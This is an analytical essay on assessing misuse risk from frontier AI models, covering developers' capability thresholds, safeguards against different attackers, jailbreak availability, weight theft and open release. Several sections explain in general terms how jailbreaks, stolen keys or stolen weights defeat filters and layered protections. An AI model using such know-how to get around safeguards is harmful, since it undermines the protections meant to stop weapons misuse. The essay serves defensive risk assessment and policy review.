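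Developers have already restricted models because they couldn't rule out harm. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) reports that several added restrictions because their models might help novices make chemical or biological weapons. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because it could find and exploit unknown software flaws. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on November 30 the company announced it would pause the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. This caution is reasonable, but being unable to rule out harm can't be the only test for restricting a model, since nobody can entirely rule out harm from a search engine either.

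### Which actors the thresholds name

Developers rarely state their limits as probabilities. They mostly use capability thresholds, which usually specify a type of actor and how much help the model gives that actor. Anthropic's thresholds are in the July 2026 version of its policy, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on December 2. OpenAI's are in its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*. In May 2026 the company added its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets legal requirements, but OpenAI (2026) described the *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation of its approach. The entries below for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI come from their 2025 frameworks, and later editions may differ.

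| Developer | Actor | Help that counts | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds | Significant help to make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon and use it | Filters, vetted exemptions, jailbreak bounties and stronger security |
| Anthropic, new weapons | A well-resourced team | Replacing a scarce, world-leading expert | The same protections for a wider range of uses, and advice to policymakers |
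| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Meaningful help with a known biological or chemical threat, beyond the tools of 2021 | No deployment until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or the model working without people | Creating a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole process unaided | Safeguards during development as well |
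| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Uplift that adds expected harm on a severe scale | The company must judge the remaining risk acceptable before general release |
| Meta | Low- and moderate-skill actors for some weapons, high-skill actors for worse ones | Significant uplift, or making an attack possible that otherwise would not be | No release in the first case, and a halt to development in the second if safeguards can't reduce the risk |
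| xAI | No particular type | Answers to restricted questions | Deployment only if the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 |

The thresholds for novices are fairly similar, apart from their baselines. OpenAI's 2021 baseline predates modern chatbots, so its threshold counts help that a comparison with last year's models would miss. xAI's threshold measures how well the safeguards work, but not how much an answer would help. It also covers only single questions, and an attacker who can keep trying may well get an answer eventually.

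Anthropic also sets out which actors a developer's safety argument should cover. For known weapons, it should cover individuals and relatively small teams. For new weapons, it should also cover well-resourced attackers. For models that can automate research, it should cover users backed by the most powerful states and the developer's own staff, up to its chief executive. This is sensible because a more capable model is worth more to a stronger attacker. But these are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following them on its own.

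Its policy also has no threshold for cyberattacks by criminals, so the extortion gang could have a long and alarming entry in the assessment without triggering anything in the policy. OpenAI's framework does cover cyberattacks, and it bases its threshold on what a model can automate rather than on who uses it.

At both OpenAI and Anthropic, executives make the final decision. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews what the model can do and how well the safeguards work. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group then judges the remaining risk and makes a recommendation, which the company's leaders can reject. A board committee oversees their decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer approve each risk report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it if the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal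 risk, which is a useful check because that argument is the easiest to abuse.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from December 2025, scored twelve developers on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored only 54%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining the risk they would tolerate, and most scored near zero on committing to look for unknown risks. The scores cover written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. Still, outsiders can't tell whether a company is keeping to a limit unless it has stated that limit.

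### What official guidance adds

In January 2025, NIST published a second draft of its guidance on managing misuse of powerful models. It advises developers to write threat profiles that connect an actor to a kind of attack, estimate the harm from each, and define in advance what level of misuse risk would be unacceptable. The guidance is voluntary, and developers choose that level themselves.

Developers that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to write scenarios for each serious risk, set measurable tiers for deciding whether the risk is acceptable, and leave a safety margin. They must also specify which attackers their security is meant to stop. The code doesn't set a common limit on risk, so two companies could both comply while accepting very different levels of risk.

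In California, a developer can face a fine of up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. The law gives developers a reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to make them vague. Breaking a promise to keep the added risk below 0.1% would be much more obvious than breaking a promise to use "appropriate" safeguards.

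### Matching safeguards to actors

A safeguard that works on an amateur may do nothing about a spy, so the assessor should estimate its effect separately for each row:

| Safeguard | Individuals and small groups | Criminal groups | States and their contractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse | Stops people who give up easily | Does little, because many tricks are public | Does very little |
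| Filters on questions and answers | Work best if the attacker needs help for weeks | Are less precise, because attacks and honest security work look alike | May fail against a dedicated team |
| Identity checks | Deter people who fear being traced | Fail against stolen identities and access keys | Fail against real scientists and front companies |
| Account bans | May end a project that depends on one account | Cost the gang time and a new account | Do little to an operation with thousands of accounts |
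| Security for the weights | Helps only by stopping others from stealing and sharing them | Stops most groups | May not stop the strongest attackers |

For filters, much depends on how long a jailbreak keeps working. In 2025 Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. Suppose one is available on a random 10% of days. An attacker who needs help on 60 separate days would have to wait about 600 days, while an attacker who needs a single session has a 96% chance of getting it within a month:

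1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

The same filter can therefore work very well against the untrained group of three but do almost nothing to stop a laboratory technician with one difficult question. As of February 2026, Anthropic knew of no such public jailbreak in at least six months, but fixing the ones its testers found privately had taken longer than it hoped.

Layers of protection also help less if one mistake defeats several of them. Three layers that each stop 90% of attackers would let through only one in 1,000 if their failures were unrelated. But a key stolen from an exempt customer might get an attacker past both the identity check and the filter.

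Testers also have to be as capable as the attackers the safeguards are meant to stop. In October 2026 Anthropic met its goal of building an internal system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) says the company might need to stop attackers more sophisticated than those participants. The system should help, but matching the participants doesn't show that it can match a state's full-time team.

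### From safeguard tests to risk

Developers need a way to turn a test result, such as testers taking 40 hours to get past a filter, into an estimate of the remaining risk. AISI worked on one with Redwood Research, MATS and MIT, and summarises it in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*. Testers first measure how much effort it takes to evade each safeguard, and the developer combines the results into an estimate of how much the safeguards slow attackers down. The developer then puts that estimate into a model of how many people would try, how many would give up and how many would succeed.

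Suppose 20 people a year would attempt an attack with an unprotected model, each with a 2% chance of success. The safeguards make 15 of them give up and halve the chances of the other five. Expected successes fall from 0.4 a year to 0.05:

20 × 2% = 0.4

5 × 1% = 0.05

If these people would have achieved 0.02 successes without the model, it now adds 0.03. The least reliable number is the 15 who give up, because testers can measure how long it takes to evade a filter but not how long someone who wants to commit mass murder will keep trying. If only ten gave up, the expected successes would double to 0.1, and the model would add 0.08.

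Under AISI's approach, the developer keeps testing the safeguards after release, for example with a jailbreak bounty, and recalculates the risk as new jailbreaks appear. If the risk becomes unacceptable, the developer improves the safeguards or changes how it offers the model. The first estimate therefore matters less, provided that the developer notices problems quickly and still controls the model.

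### What an exclusion does to the total

An attacker who steals the weights can run the model without any filters. Anthropic's defences against theft include limits on how fast data can leave its network, and a rule that a second employee must approve access to the weights. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic says that these defences should stop most attackers, but it excludes three kinds:

- state programmes that specifically target the company
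- roughly ten other groups with state-level resources or backing
- sophisticated insiders, including people with lasting access to systems that process the weights

Defending against such attackers, it says, would take more investment in security than it has made so far.

Until May 2025, Anthropic excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. It then widened the exclusion for two reasons. The biological danger it was considering required many people to have a model without safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft, and few employees would be able to steal the weights. The second reason is fair as a point about the number of thieves, but it doesn't address the risk that a single thief shares the weights widely. Anthropic's February report judges this unlikely, partly because the company might notice a widely available copy and get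 it shut down.

In the earlier example, the total bound is 0.09% with safeguards and 0.41% without them. If there is a 10% chance that an excluded attacker steals the weights and makes them public, the bound becomes

0.9 × 0.09% + 0.1 × 0.41% ≈ 0.12%

This is above the company's limit of 0.1%. If the thief is a state that keeps the weights to itself, the company loses protection only against states, and the total is about 0.095%, just under the limit. To stay under the limit even if a thief would publish the weights, the company has to argue that the chance of theft is no more than about 3% a year. Without an argument about the chance of theft, it can defend only a bound of 0.41%.

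A security plan can reasonably exclude some attackers, because protecting against all of them may be unaffordable. But the assessor can't then count the risk from those attackers as zero. The total risk should either include an upper limit on the chance that they steal the model's weights or carry a label such as "0.09%, excluding theft of the weights by states and insiders".

### When the developer can't withdraw the model

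Publishing the weights has much the same effect as a theft that is certain to succeed. Users can run the model without filters or account bans and train it further to remove its refusals. The developer should therefore use the column for a model without safeguards, which gives 0.41% a year in the example. It also has to consider tools that don't exist yet, because people may combine the model with better software in two years.

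AISI's method of recalculating the risk and changing the deployment doesn't work here, because copies of the model can't be recalled after release. A later review can still help to warn governments or speed up defences. If the 0.41% bound held every year for five years, the total risk would be at most about 2%. A company that ran the model on its own servers and withdrew it after a year would have accepted a risk of at most 0.09%.

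Supporters of open release can reply that somebody else would soon have published an equally capable model. If that were certain to happen seven months later, the marginal risk would last only seven months:

0.41% × 7 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.24%

This is much less than 2%, but still above the company's limit. The reply also fails if the other developer is using the same reasoning to decide whether to publish.

A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, as Anthropic did to some extent with Claude Opus 4.6. But the company thinks a sophisticated attacker who had the weights might undo this with further training, so testers should try to restore the missing abilities before the weights are published. The developer could also run the model on its own servers for several months first to learn some of what people want to do with it. That trial wouldn't show what they could do with altered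 copies, so publishing the weights would still need a larger safety margin than keeping the model on the developer's servers.

### What a reviewer should check

A reviewer can agree with a rating and still find the argument for it inadequate. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, did so when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 claim that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The claim did not cover misuse in general or the ratings for chemical and biological weapons, which METR did not review, but the faults METR found in the argument could occur in any assessment.

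Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer the survey offered was "unlikely", defined as less than 50%. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that this answer is compatible with any risk from 0% to 50%, so it can't support a conclusion that the risk is "very low".

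Five employees at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on them, but warned that following up only with people who gave worrying answers could bias the result. METR agreed with the rating because of other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without credible reports of automated research. Anthropic will not have such a record when it decides about its next model.

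A reviewer of a misuse assessment should check at least the following:

1. The assessment names its baseline and uses it throughout.
2. Every type of actor has an entry or an explicit exclusion, and the total mentions the exclusions. Contractors, insiders and the developer's home government are easy to leave out.
3. Each important premise could turn out to be false, and the assessor says what would show it. "Attackers need weeks of help" passes, because a trial in which people succeed after a single session would refute it. "Our safeguards are robust" does not.
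4. Rating words such as "low" have definitions, including an upper limit.
5. The assessment records dissent. If five of 16 people disagreed at first, it should give their original answers, their later ones and their reasons for changing.

The reviewer also needs access and independence. METR saw private material for its review. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it requested no redactions. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic, which he heads, has since begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. They could check whether a filter is running, which a reader of a finished report can't do. But staying independent is harder in a developer's offices, so these evaluators should be free to publish their disagreements.

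### What should reopen the assessment

A review every few months is useful, but the assessor should also list events that would reopen the assessment at once. Each should correspond to a premise:

| Event | What to reconsider |
|---|---|
| A new model is much more capable, or a trial finds a gain that earlier trials missed. | Uplift for every type of actor |
| A jailbreak keeps working for weeks, or criminals pay more for one than the developer's bounty. | How many attackers the filters stop |
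| Someone steals the weights, or keys leak from an exempt customer. | Every figure that assumes working safeguards |
| A comparable open model appears. | The baseline and what attackers could use instead |
| A war starts, or a group announces a new aim. | Motive and deterrence |
| Somebody attempts an attack, even unsuccessfully. | The number of actors and where they get stuck |
| A defence reaches most potential victims, or a promised one doesn't work. | The chance of success and the damage |

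Some of these events should lower the estimate. If a company revises its ratings in only one direction, they will gradually stop matching the evidence.

Anthropic already watches for several of them, including signs that criminals value jailbreaks more than the company does. It also sends identical test questions to three platforms that offer its models, to check that the filters block the same material on each. These tests didn't catch the gap in the filters for contractors' conversations, so a developer should start by listing every route to the model, including internal ones.

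Under its July 2026 policy, Anthropic must publish a new analysis between its regular reports when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. A model used only inside the company can also require an analysis within 30 days, but only because of dangers from misaligned AI or automated research. A large improvement in an internal model's biology capabilities wouldn't alone require one. A misuse assessment should cover that case too, because an employee could misuse the model.

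### When skill no longer separates the tiers

If a model can supply the skill that separates amateurs from experts, sorting attackers by skill may no longer make sense. Criminals' skill is already a weaker predictor of how much harm they can do with AI than it used to be. Assessors can instead sort attackers by motive, access and resources, which a model can't easily supply. Access could be to a laboratory, a password or a national telephone network, and resources include money, equipment and people.

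Suppose 1,000 people want to carry out an attack that takes both a skill and access to a laboratory. Ten have the skill, 100 have access and five have both. Without a model, five people can carry out the attack. If a model gives everyone the skill, 100 can:

| | Has access | No access |
|---|---|---|
| Has the skill | 5 | 5 |
| Lacks the skill | 95 | 895 |

The whole increase comes from the 95 people who have access but lack the skill. An assessor who sorts people by skill puts these 95 in the same tier as 895 people whom the model doesn't help. Sorting by access separates the two groups, and suggests that controls on laboratories may now achieve more than another filter.

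Skill is still worth keeping in the table because the assessor can't calculate uplift without knowing what people could do before they had the model. In the example, a table without skill would show that 100 people have access, but not that only five of them were dangerous before.

Skill may also affect how much people get from a model. The novices who scored lower with AI than the best model scored alone evidently couldn't always recognise a good answer. If Brent and McKelvey are right about hands-on knowledge, models will close the gap between novices and experts sooner. But the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models didn't show novices catching up with experts, so treating a school-leaver and a virologist alike would be premature.

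When a model moves people into a more capable tier, the mix of motives in that tier can change too, because people who skip years of training also skip whatever filtering it did. They might be more or less willing to attempt attacks than today's experts, so the assessor can't assume the same rate of attempts, and the bound should allow for both possibilities.

It makes sense to use two tables, one without the model and one with it. The first sorts people by motive and by everything they can do without the model, including skill. The second leaves out skill and sorts them by motive, access and resources wherever evidence shows that the model has closed the skill gap. Good evidence would be a trial in which unskilled people with the model do as well at a step as skilled people without it. The assessor should decide whether to leave out skill separately for each step, because a model that designs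 an experiment perfectly may still be no help in carrying it out.

The assessor should fill in the second table twice, once with the safeguards working and once without them. A working filter leaves existing differences in skill largely in place among people who can't get past it, but anyone with the model's weights has whatever skill the model can supply.

The case for redrawing the tiers is already strong for cyberattacks. A lone extortionist with a capable model may belong with the four-person gang, since both want money and can rent the same servers. A government contractor belongs in a different tier even if it is no better at hacking, because the government can provide legal protection and access to telephone networks. For biological weapons, the untrained group of three should stay separate from a technician with a laboratory, and the technician's access to the laboratory is now at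 least as good a reason for this as the technician's skill.
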